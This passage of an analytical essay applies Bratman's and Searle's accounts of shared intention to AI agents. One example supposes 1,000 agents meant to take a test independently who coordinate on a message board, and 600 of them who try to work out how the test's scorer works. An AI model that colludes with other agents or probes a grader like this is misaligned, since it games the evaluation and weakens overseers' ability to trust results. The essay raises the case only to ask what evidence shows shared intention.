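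If the database agent waits, but its agreement to Monday doesn't affect what work it takes on in the meantime, a weaker kind of shared intention would describe the pair better than Bratman's. If it switches the service over without waiting, that is evidence that the agents shared no intention, though each may have intended to do its own job. If it waits only because a program blocks the switch until the client is ready, the program is enough to explain the coordination, whatever the agents intend.

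### A thousand agents and a message board

An observer can follow what each agent does when there are only two, but a much larger group makes the problem harder. Suppose 1,000 agents take the same test, each meant to work alone, but find a message board where they can write to one another. They post 60,000 messages, and 600 of the agents join an attempt to find out how the test's scorer works.

That is an average of 60 messages per agent, so the agents are not working in isolation. But the totals don't show how long each agent kept a plan. Some agents may have decided on a task, told the others and carried it out much later. Others may have read the board, done whatever looked useful next and posted the result, in which case a plan could have stayed on the board even though no agent kept it.

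The common motive doesn't show that the agents share an intention either. Agents taking the same test could each have a reason to find out how the scorer works, just as everyone in Searle's park has a reason to run for shelter when it rains. The messages make coincidence much less likely than in the park, but agents can influence one another without each intending that they act together.

To find an individual plan that persisted, an investigator would have to follow one agent through the record, from when it settled on doing something later to when it acted, and look for signs of stability, guidance and filtering in between. Counts of messages and participants don't provide this evidence. The same counts could occur if hundreds of agents shared an intention in Bratman's sense, if they shared one in a weaker sense, or if a board coordinated a long series of short-lived decisions.
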